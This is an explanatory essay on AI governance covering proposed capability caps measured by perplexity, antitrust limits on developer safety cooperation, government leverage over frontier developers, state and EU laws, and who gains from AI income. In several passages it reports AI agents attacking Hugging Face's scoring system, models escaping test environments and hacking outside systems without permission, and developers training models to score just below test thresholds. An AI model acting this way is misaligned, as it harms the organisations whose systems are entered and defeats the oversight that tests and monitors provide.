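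They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity is another way of expressing a model's loss, its average error when it predicts text it has not seen. If L is the loss, calculated with natural logarithms, then

perplexity = e^L.

A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

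The limits would change over time, and how fast they changed would matter a great deal. Suppose developers allowed loss to fall by 0.022 a year, OpenAI's average pace between 2022 and early 2026. At its pace since then, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would use up a year's allowance in about seven weeks.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, publishing Anthropic's perplexity figures and offering to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 supports his argument, because it barely changed the models' loss. A limit on perplexity would therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress.

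Kaplan also expects developers to respond to the limit by using more reinforcement learning, which the limit would not restrict. That could make a safety agreement counterproductive. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for earning good scores, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to break into the system that scored them. Measuring how well a model predicts text would be unlikely to reveal such behaviour.

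His remaining objection is that the measure is easy to game. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the test text slightly less accurately without changing its other abilities. The developers would also need a shared sample of text that none of them had trained on, whereas OpenAI tested its models on its own code.

The proposal is still useful as a warning, since a sudden fall in loss may reveal progress that a company has not yet turned into a product. But a cartel also needs a simple number that competitors can compare, to catch members who break their promises. An agreement to keep perplexity above a minimum would therefore be among the legally riskiest the developers could make.

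### Which agreements carry the most risk?

The table sorts four possible agreements by their risk under section 1. It applies Felstead's general analysis, and a court could judge any particular contract differently.

| Agreement | Legal risk | Likely test | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share reports of incidents | Low | Rule of reason | Reports may reveal release dates or product plans |
| Adopt common safety tests | Low to moderate | Rule of reason | Large companies may design tests that new ones cannot afford |
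| Delay a release together | High | Possibly per se | Customers get a product later than they otherwise would |
| Cap capability growth | Very high | Probably per se | The agreement limits innovation across the whole industry |

Developers already cooperate in some of the safer ways. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. Testing unreleased models would reveal more about future dangers, but also more about a competitor's plans. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that funds safety research and has an agreement for sharing information.

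The legal risk of a joint delay depends on how the developers arrange it. In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme that begins with tests for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models. Other developers hear about the failure and pause similar work too. All resume only after they understand the danger and have adequate safeguards.

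Felstead considers four versions of this scheme, including three that differ in antitrust risk. The risk is low if each developer pauses voluntarily under public pressure, without promising anything to the others. If developers sign a contract to pause together, a court could treat it as an ordinary agreement to restrict output and rule it illegal without considering safety arguments. A law requiring the pause would remove the antitrust problem.

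In his remaining version, each developer separately hires the same outside auditor, rather than signing a contract with the other developers, and promises to pause if the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed. One company's failed test would still reduce another's output, so a court might infer a single agreement from the separate contracts. But an independent auditor with objective tests would give the developers a better argument for applying the rule of reason, because they would have less room to call a pause whenever sales were slow.

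### Ways to make cooperation legal

The Department of Justice (DOJ), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers can all bring antitrust cases. A promise by one of them not to sue does not bind the others, so the available remedies protect developers to very different degrees.

| Remedy | Could it cover a joint slowdown? | Would it protect developers from customers' lawsuits? |
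|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Yes, but only as a statement of enforcement policy | No |
| Business review letter | Yes, for one specific proposal | No |
| Standards body or registered research venture | Not under current law | Partly |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Yes, if Congress included it | Yes |
| Limit imposed by government | Yes | Yes, for whatever the law requires |

Guidance would be the quickest to change. From 2000 the DOJ and FTC had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements that were very unlikely to do harm. One zone covered firms with a combined market share of 20% or less. Another covered joint research when at least three independent research efforts could replace it. Felstead doubts that such tests would help frontier developers. A slowdown is useful only if nearly all of them join, which would leave few independent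 efforts outside the agreement.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Felstead hopes new leaders will replace them with a version that protects safety research. Ferguson was one of two FTC commissioners who opposed the withdrawal, and his doubts about an exemption do not rule out guidance, which would still let the agencies sue over a slowdown they considered a cartel.

In a business review letter, the DOJ tells companies how it would probably respond to a plan they have described. The process suits a detailed proposal, such as a contract with a common auditor. The companies would have to disclose the plan before carrying it out, which would also let officials find parts unrelated to safety.

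Registering a joint research project offers some protection from private lawsuits. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying ventures and standards bodies. Those that notify the agencies and lose a case pay only actual damages, rather than triple. If an agreement cost 10 million subscribers $1 a month each for a year, the damages would be $120 million instead of $360 million.

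Joint safety tests would probably qualify under the Act, but it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product. Felstead thinks this exclusion may rule out development pauses. The Act also protects standards bodies but not the companies that take part in them. He suggests amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, through a transparent process with a time limit and a review. These conditions would fit a delay to one dangerous model much better than a permanent cap on capability.

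Congress could also exempt some activities completely. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 let companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. A draft by the Law Reform Institute would do the same for information and assistance that help prevent or reduce risks from frontier models. The exemption would protect companies from other antitrust claims, but the government could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. Felstead supports this idea because warnings about a dangerous model are most useful when they arrive quickly.

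Senators have tried to pass something similar. Earlier in 2026, they secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence policy bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have backed protection for sharing information about threats. The plaintiffs in *Buist* noted in September that Congress had enacted no exemption. In mid-November, antitrust experts were still debating whether it should.

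### The case against an exemption

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse, but proposes a way to organise safety talks until Washington has better leadership.

Most of the experts surveyed by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also opposed a formal exemption, though many would welcome guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of agreeing on anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Others feared that Congress would write a bad rule, or one that new technology would soon make obsolete, whereas guidance is easier to correct. A few wanted no special treatment at all, and at least one was open to an exemption.

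The survey is useful for understanding the objections, but it is weak evidence of how widely experts share them. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the contributors and published only a few of their replies, without names. The Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating new capabilities, so an expert who opposed an exemption for that might still support one for sharing incident reports.

The accusation that leading developers want an agreement in order to shut out competitors is more convincing for some agreements than for others. A costly safety test can keep small companies out of a market, whereas a slowdown that binds only the leaders gives followers time to catch up. The leaders would then have a reason to ask for rules that bind followers too. So would anyone worried about safety, since a follower could otherwise build the dangerous model a few months later. Officials can examine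 whether the rules burden small companies more than safety requires, even though they can't infer the motive from the request.

### The case for permitted cooperation

Felstead accepts that most forms of safety cooperation are probably legal already. He thinks courts would usually uphold joint testing and incident sharing under the rule of reason. The lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room to work together than the debate about a waiver suggests.

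Felstead thinks legal uncertainty discourages companies from coordinating on safety even when they would win in court. A lawsuit takes years and is expensive, while most of the benefit of sharing a warning goes to other people. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. The *Buist* case makes this concern more credible, because customers sued within a week of Amodei's essay. But fear of lawsuits did not stop OpenAI from working with its rivals, so the effect may be smaller than Felstead expects.

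His argument is strongest for sharing information. If one developer discovers that its agents can escape from a common type of test environment, every other developer should know the same day. Customers lose almost nothing from such a warning. It would also be hard to form a cartel under an exemption limited to sharing information, provided that the exemption excluded prices, release dates and product plans.

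A joint slowdown is harder to justify because the harm to competition is the purpose of the agreement. Its supporters cannot promise customers better products sooner, so they have to argue that avoiding a catastrophe is worth the delay. The Supreme Court has said that this decision belongs to Congress, not to competitors. In the race models, a common rule reduces risk far more than restraint by one developer, which supports the claimed safety benefit but does not show that the companies should write the rule.

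Government could impose the limit instead. Developers may lobby for such a law together, because antitrust law generally permits joint appeals to government, even for rules that would reduce competition. In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Officials would then decide when to relax a limit, and companies that ignored it would face penalties, so developers would not have to rely on one another's promises.

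In September, however, Amodei thought that a group of agents capable of taking over the internet might be only 6 to 12 months away, and Congress often takes longer than that to pass a major law. Developers could start a private agreement within days. If his forecast is roughly right, an exemption is best justified as a temporary measure that expires on a fixed date, with an outside auditor deciding when a pause begins.

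## Do governments control frontier developers, or the reverse?

A law that limited AI development would work only if the government could enforce it against companies it depends on. The United States could order any American developer to stop work, but it also buys the developers' models and relies on their staff to explain what unreleased models can do. The two sides therefore bargain, and the result depends partly on how many developers the government can choose from.

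### What each side holds

| Source of power | Who holds it | What it can achieve | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical expertise | Developers | Shapes what officials believe is possible | Governments can hire experts and run their own tests |
| Knowledge of unreleased models | Developers | Lets a company choose what officials learn | Disclosure laws and whistleblowers |
| Campaign money | Developers, their executives and investors | Helps friendly candidates and frightens others | Rival developers may fund the other side |
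| Economic and military dependence | Developers | Makes it expensive to punish a company | Other suppliers |
| Legislation | Governments | Binds companies that would never volunteer | Slow to pass, and open to lobbying |
| Procurement | Governments | Rewards companies that cooperate | Small next to commercial sales |
| Export permission | Governments | Can cut off foreign customers in a day | Harms allies and defenders too |
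| Blocking a release | Governments | Stops a model before it spreads | Needs a legal basis and officials who understand the model |

Governments could also buy shares in developers or build models themselves.

The US government matters less as a customer than its size suggests. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, which would pay for less than two days of computing at the rate Anthropic was spending in the third quarter of 2026.

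Knowledge of unreleased models is probably the developers' biggest advantage over governments. On 29 September 2026 the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Officials cannot act on warnings that stay inside a company, whatever their legal powers.

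The government's most forceful tool is its power to stop a release, and developers have no tool that works as fast on a government. When the Commerce Department's export order arrived on 12 June, Anthropic shut off its two best models the same night for customers everywhere.

### How regulatory capture works

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts towards the interests of the firms it is meant to govern. It can happen without bribery, because an honest official who learns everything about a technology from the companies that sell it may come to see every problem as they do.

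For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how companies influence it. Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 interviews. A company that persuades Congress to spend a year on one danger leaves it less time for others. Advocacy, including lobbying, came up in 13 interviews. Ten experts described academic capture, in which researchers depend on companies for money, computing or jobs. Nine pointed to companies' control of information. Seven mentioned the media, and seven mentioned status, meaning that officials defer to famous founders and enjoy their company.

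The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that served some goals at the expense of others. This worry differs from the complaint that big AI companies want heavy regulation to keep out competitors.

The study records what informed people believe, and 17 interviews cannot show how often companies changed a policy. It is also hard to tell capture from persuasion. A developer that talks officials out of a badly designed rule has influenced them, but the public may be better off.

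### Election money on both sides

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100 million and says it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gives as an individual. The group wants a single national framework for AI instead of separate state laws.

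Anthropic has funded the other side. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards and has affiliated super PACs that support candidates from both parties. Leading the Future had raised about six times that amount, though Public First Action also has other donors. These are early fundraising figures, and the groups' final spending on the November elections could differ considerably.

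Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. A campaign like this could affect policy even if it changed no votes, because other legislators would see that they might be targeted for sponsoring such a bill. Election results are a poor measure of the group's influence, since political groups often support candidates who would have won anyway.

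State laws are mixed evidence of developers' influence. Illinois adopted a frontier AI law in July 2026, almost a year after Leading the Future began, so the group's money did not stop states from acting. But New York's law, which the governor signed in December 2025, ended up weaker than the bill the legislature had approved. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. Industry had lobbied against the original bill, though the governor may have had other reasons to want a law closer to California's.

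Developers disagree, so it is often a mistake to judge the industry's influence as a whole. OpenAI's president and Anthropic fund opposing campaigns on state regulation, and each side's advertisements give voters some protection against the other's. Voters lose that protection when the leading companies agree, as in their request for an antitrust exemption, because no rival of similar wealth then has a reason to fund the opposing case.

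### The June 2026 order

The clearest case of companies changing a federal policy is an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Officials had first proposed that developers give the government access to their most advanced models 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign that version on 21 May but cancelled the signing. According to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, AI companies and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had warned that 90 days was too long for such a fast-moving industry. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also connects the delay to calls from Sacks and technology executives. The signed version cut the period to 30 days and changed little else.

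However, executives at several of the largest companies told officials that models were becoming more powerful and that the order could not be delayed indefinitely. Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had also pushed to revive it. The objection to a 90-day review also had some merit, because if followers catch up in six months, the review uses up half of a developer's lead, while a 30-day review uses up a sixth. The episode shows that the companies could set the terms of their cooperation, and Trump signed once he felt that enough of them accepted the order.

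The final order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of those abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and defends military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to select. Press reports described this as 30 days before public release, but the public might wait considerably longer.

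Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using it to create a mandatory licence. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers that refusing would bring no penalties but might make it harder to win government contracts or be chosen as trusted partners. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reports that in August, with the details still under discussion, technology companies were proposing safety measures to the White House to keep their federal contracts.

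Developers also have testing agreements with the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic made theirs in August 2024 with an office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that those three companies have since agreed to share early versions of their models, and the same office leads the evaluations. These agreements reduce the government's dependence on what companies tell it. But a developer that volunteered for testing can stop, and a test result does not by itself give officials the right to block anything.

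Outsiders know little about how this works in practice. The administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The NSA's deputy director said in late August that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still secret in mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) asks which models it covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

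Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and the events of June support that description. The export order against Anthropic came ten days after Trump had disclaimed any licensing, and some customers then needed the government's approval to get Mythos 5 back. Developers will probably take voluntary requests from the government seriously as a result.

Officials have a reasonable case for keeping the hacking tests classified. A developer that knew their exact contents could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn something from the tests. Hiding the procedure is harder to justify, including who decides, how long a review can take and how a company can appeal. Unless those rules are public, outsiders cannot tell whether officials are being strict with developers, lenient with their friends, or both.

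### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about what a company can forbid the government to do with its model. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, refused.

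Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months for departments that relied on them. Hegseth also declared the company a supply chain risk. The government normally reserves this label for suppliers that a foreign enemy might use for sabotage, and it can also shut a company out of other military contractors' business. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work. OpenAI said the agreement reflected similar limits, but it accepted use for all lawful purposes.

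The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can outlaw a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei. A military that needed a supplier's permission for lawful operations could also lose a vital tool in the middle of a war. Anthropic replied that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI that can combine scattered public records into a profile of almost anyone.

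The punishment can be excessive even if both sides are right about this. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from another supplier. Labelling the company a security threat goes much further, because every other contractor sees what happens to firms that refuse.

Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's directive and one of the Pentagon's designations. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which would violate the First Amendment. The Pentagon had made its other designation under a different statute, which falls under an appeals court in Washington. On 8 April that court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Anthropic was therefore still excluded from Pentagon contracts, but other agencies could use its models. Neither decision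 settled whether the designations were lawful.

The number of suppliers affected what each side could do. For a time Claude had been the only frontier model on the military's classified networks, so the Pentagon needed months to remove it. The government could remove it because OpenAI and xAI were willing to take its place. If Anthropic had been the only developer, the Pentagon would have had to accept its terms or take control of the company. With ten developers, Anthropic's refusal and its safeguards would hardly have mattered, since any of the others could have agreed to what it refused.

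The punishment also had limits. Within weeks of the ban, officials were talking to Anthropic about Mythos Preview because the government needed to understand its hacking abilities. In November the company sold more than $90 billion of shares to the public. The threat of losing federal contracts is evidently not enough to control a company with that much commercial demand, although a supply chain label that scared away its commercial partners might have been enough.

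### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's new name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta and Musk for xAI. The other signatories were Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang. The companies that train or deploy frontier models promised four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length.

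| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff who train and deploy models | Monitor capabilities and alignment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking other systems |
| 2 | A separate internal team | Checks that the controls and monitoring work and that staff fix problems |
| 3 | An outside auditor or evaluator | Assesses independently whether the controls work |
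| 4 | An independent committee of the board | Receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes problems |

The emphasis on hacking reflected recent events. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude got into other organisations' systems without permission. The six companies that signed the accord also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

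The accord describes sensible practices, and banks use a similar arrangement of internal checks and audits. But it creates no legal requirements and has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to a committee of the company's own board, not to a government agency that could stop a release.

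The fourth layer is weakest at Meta and xAI, where one person controls the board. Committee members at either company can be independent in the sense that they have no other job there, but they keep their seats only as long as that person is content with them. OpenAI's safety committee already had stronger powers than the accord specifies.

The accord might have some indirect legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive customers. A company that publicly promised an outside audit and never arranged one would risk being sued. How large that risk is depends on whether the commission's leaders want to sue companies that have just signed a pact with the president.

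According to Basu, Amodei and Sacks disagreed about how much the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. Both readings fit the text, which leaves open whether the commitments should eventually become law.

Congress could have begun on such a law the same day, when Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. Senators often block bills this way, so his objection is weak evidence of how a full vote would have gone. Earlier that month, senators from both parties had been negotiating a broader draft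 that would have given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would also have let the federal government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

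### Rules with legal force

American developers nevertheless face binding rules, most of them written outside Washington.

| Rule | Who must comply | Main duties | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Since January 2026 |
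| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| The EU's AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful | Document models; assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful | Commission enforcement since August 2026 |

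The audits that Illinois law requires resemble the accord's third layer, but only the accord lets a company quietly drop its auditor. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits.

The state laws mostly require companies to disclose their plans and follow them. They don't ban the release of models above a set level of risk, and the fines are small for companies of this size. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic was spending on computing about every fifteen minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Publicity and private lawsuits probably deter developers more than the fines do. Disclosure also helps with the government's greatest disadvantage, which is not knowing what is happening inside the companies.

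European officials have much stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, over agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research.

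Europe has difficulty controlling the leading developers because they are foreign. It can bar a model from a market of 450 million people, which is a serious threat to a company that wants to sell there. But European hospitals and banks would also lose the model, and a developer might respond by releasing its best systems in Europe last. Euro-area governments have already experienced this with Mythos Preview.

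Three proposals in Congress would give American officials some similar powers. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the draft that senators discussed in September.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would include the power to block dangerous models but no binding federal safety standards.
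- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would place government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

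The SAFE AI Act would turn Amodei's embedded evaluators and speed limits into law, and its liability rule would address the problem that developers bear only part of the harm they cause. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until the middle of 2028.

### Do safety rules protect the leaders?

A common objection to regulation is that it protects the companies it is supposed to restrain. Compliance has fixed costs, and a large firm can spread them over more sales. If writing safety reports and hiring auditors cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with revenue of $500 million would spend 1% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $10 million would spend half. The leading developers could then support strict rules and benefit from having fewer competitors.

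The state laws are a poor example of this. California and New York put their main duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million, so the company with $10 million would not have to write a safety framework. California does require smaller developers to publish some information and report serious incidents, but only if they have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Training on that scale costs tens of millions of dollars or more, so any developer these rules cover can afford to write a report.

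The companies' behaviour only partly fits the objection. If the state laws protected the leaders, OpenAI's president would have little reason to help pay for a campaign against state regulation. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in many startups, has more reason to fear rules that favour big companies, but startups below the threshold have the least to lose from these laws. Anthropic supports regulation that its own practices already satisfy, so it may gain an advantage over large competitors that have to change theirs, but that would not keep newcomers out.

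The thresholds leave a safety gap because revenue is a bad measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a startup founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised billions of dollars while it had nothing to sell. A laboratory like this could train a very capable model for internal use and escape most duties under both laws. A developer that gives its models away could also escape them. Legislators could close the gap by counting what a company spends on computing as well as what it earns, which would cover rich laboratories with no customers and still exempt small firms. The EU already uses computing power to help identify the models that need extra precautions.

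Requiring approval before release could protect leading companies from competition more than requiring disclosure does. A company with several successful models can keep selling them during a three-month review of a new one, while a startup with only one model earns nothing until the review ends. The MONITOR Act would need short deadlines and a reasonable threshold to avoid this.

Secret arrangements may be worse still. Under the June order, the government and participating developers together choose which organisations get early access to the best models. A new company cannot prepare for a framework it has not read, and its executives are less likely to have direct access to a presidential adviser. A published law with a revenue threshold treats newcomers more fairly than an unpublished agreement between officials and the companies already taking part, although opponents of regulation often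 describe laws as burdensome and voluntary cooperation as light.

### Should developers set their own pace?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that it is a mistake to let AI companies design their own oversight, though he accepts that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom and that Amodei sincerely worries about it. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slower pace, and Karpf argues that every one of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic. The company could also revise them whenever they became inconvenient. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise about safeguards makes this concern more credible.

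Karpf's most specific criticism is of Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the government supervisors who work inside banks. Banks admit those supervisors because the law requires it and they can be punished for refusing, whereas evaluators whom Anthropic invites depend on Anthropic. Anthropic also advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and Karpf expects that an evaluator who does similar work beside its staff for a fifth of that pay will eventually apply for one. He thinks the evaluators would end up less like bank supervisors than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to challenge its lucrative client Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001.

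METR has so far behaved better than this comparison suggests. In October 2026 it publicly described Anthropic's risk report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and Arthur Andersen never wrote anything like that about Enron. But METR's experience supports Karpf's point about authority, because Anthropic decided which of its evidence the public could see.

Karpf's charge that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself was fairer in September than it is now, because in November Amodei proposed legislation with speed limits that officials would enforce. Karpf could reply that a company that helps write such a law will try to write it in its own favour, and the history of the June order gives that argument some support. He also cites Lina Khan's argument that the FTC could do more under existing law to hold AI companies liable for harm.

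Government inspection also has problems. Inspectors would face the same temptation to leave for much better-paid jobs, and officials who cannot judge a model themselves will rely on the company's explanation of it. The Pentagon dispute also showed the danger that an administration with the power to block models could use it to punish a company for its opinions. Bank regulation suggests a partial solution to the pay problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, is funded largely by fees on those banks and pays its examiners more than most civil servants earn. An AI regulator funded the same way could compete for at least some of the people METR hires, and developers would have no right to dismiss its inspectors.

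## Who would receive the income from general AI, and should the public own a share?

When a company replaces an employee with software, the money it used to pay in wages goes to someone else. Suppose an accounting firm replaces an accountant who earns $100,000 a year with an AI system that does the same work with $5,000 of computing. The accountant loses the job however many developers sell such systems, but the number of developers affects who gets the money. If there is only one, it can charge almost $100,000 and keep about $95,000. If several sell equally good systems, they undercut one another until the price is not much above $5,000. The accounting firm then saves most of the salary, and if it has competitors of its own, it has to pass much of the saving on to clients in lower fees.

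Competition between developers helps clients less if chips are scarce. The developers then bid up the price of computing, and much of the $95,000 goes to the owners of chips and data centres.

Workers in most rich countries receive more than half of national income, so general AI could move a great deal of money in this way. This is still a forecast, and the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) found no evidence, as of July, that AI had caused widespread disruption to jobs.

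### High profits or low prices

Sales of generative AI came to about $3 billion in 2023, in a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. By May 2026, Anthropic alone was earning at a rate of almost $47 billion a year, according to Fortune (2026). Korinek and Vipra point out that if AI could do any intellectual work, the market for models "would be the entire economy". Their warning about concentrated power refers to this scenario, in which competition policy would have to protect people from private rule as well as high prices. They call the scenario speculative and also cite the economist Daron Acemoglu, who estimated that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth over a decade, an effect small enough to make the issue minor in economic history.

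Goldstein and Salib's 2045 scenario assumes that competition between AI companies lasts. Four companies take in $10 trillion each and keep 1% as profit. The world economy grows by 10% a year, from $110 trillion today to $672 trillion, and the four companies have automated about 6% of it. Each company's profit of $100 billion is a smaller share of world output than Google's profit is now. Investors do badly, customers get most of the benefit, and wealth inequality may fall. If the four companies had a margin of 40%, they would earn $16 trillion between them, or 2.4% of world output instead of 0.06%.

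People still do most of the work in the scenario, so it has little bearing on a world without jobs. Low prices greatly help people with an income, but an accountant who cannot find work may be unable to pay even much lower prices, and rent might not fall at all.

### The intelligence curse

Most governments rely on taxes on people's wages and spending. This gives even selfish rulers a reason to fund schools, hospitals and roads, because healthy, educated people earn more and pay more tax. A government that relies on oil income needs only a few thousand workers and some foreign engineers, so it can neglect everyone else and still pay its army. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, and they call the bad government that often results the resource curse.

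*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that AI could put every government in a similar position. If AI systems do most of the work, companies earn their money without employees and governments collect their taxes from those companies, so neither gains much by investing in ordinary people. This could happen without malice, as companies and officials respond to the new incentives. People would also lose the threat of a strike, which workers have often used to win rights from reluctant governments.

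Drago and Laine propose making AI safer without centralising control of it, spreading AI tools that make workers more useful instead of replacing them, and strengthening democratic institutions before people lose their economic importance.

The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a similar danger in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He thinks human-level AI could concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions, though he calls this a tail risk, an unlikely but very harmful outcome. He also thinks AI could bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

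### Do oil states support the argument?

Norway has had large oil revenues for decades, saves most of the money in a public fund, and is still one of the world's best-governed democracies. Alaska has its own oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. These examples show that a government can receive money from a resource without abandoning its citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and Alaska is part of one. The examples are therefore weaker evidence that citizens could win good institutions after losing their economic importance.

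The resource curse is disputed. Countries such as Norway and Congo differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot isolate the effect of oil or minerals. In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead compared each country with its own past, using records that in some cases went back more than a century. They found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals.

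Elections are another reason for doubt. Retired people do little paid work and most pay less tax than they did before retiring, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare because they vote. If most people were in the same position, politicians would have even more reason to seek their votes.

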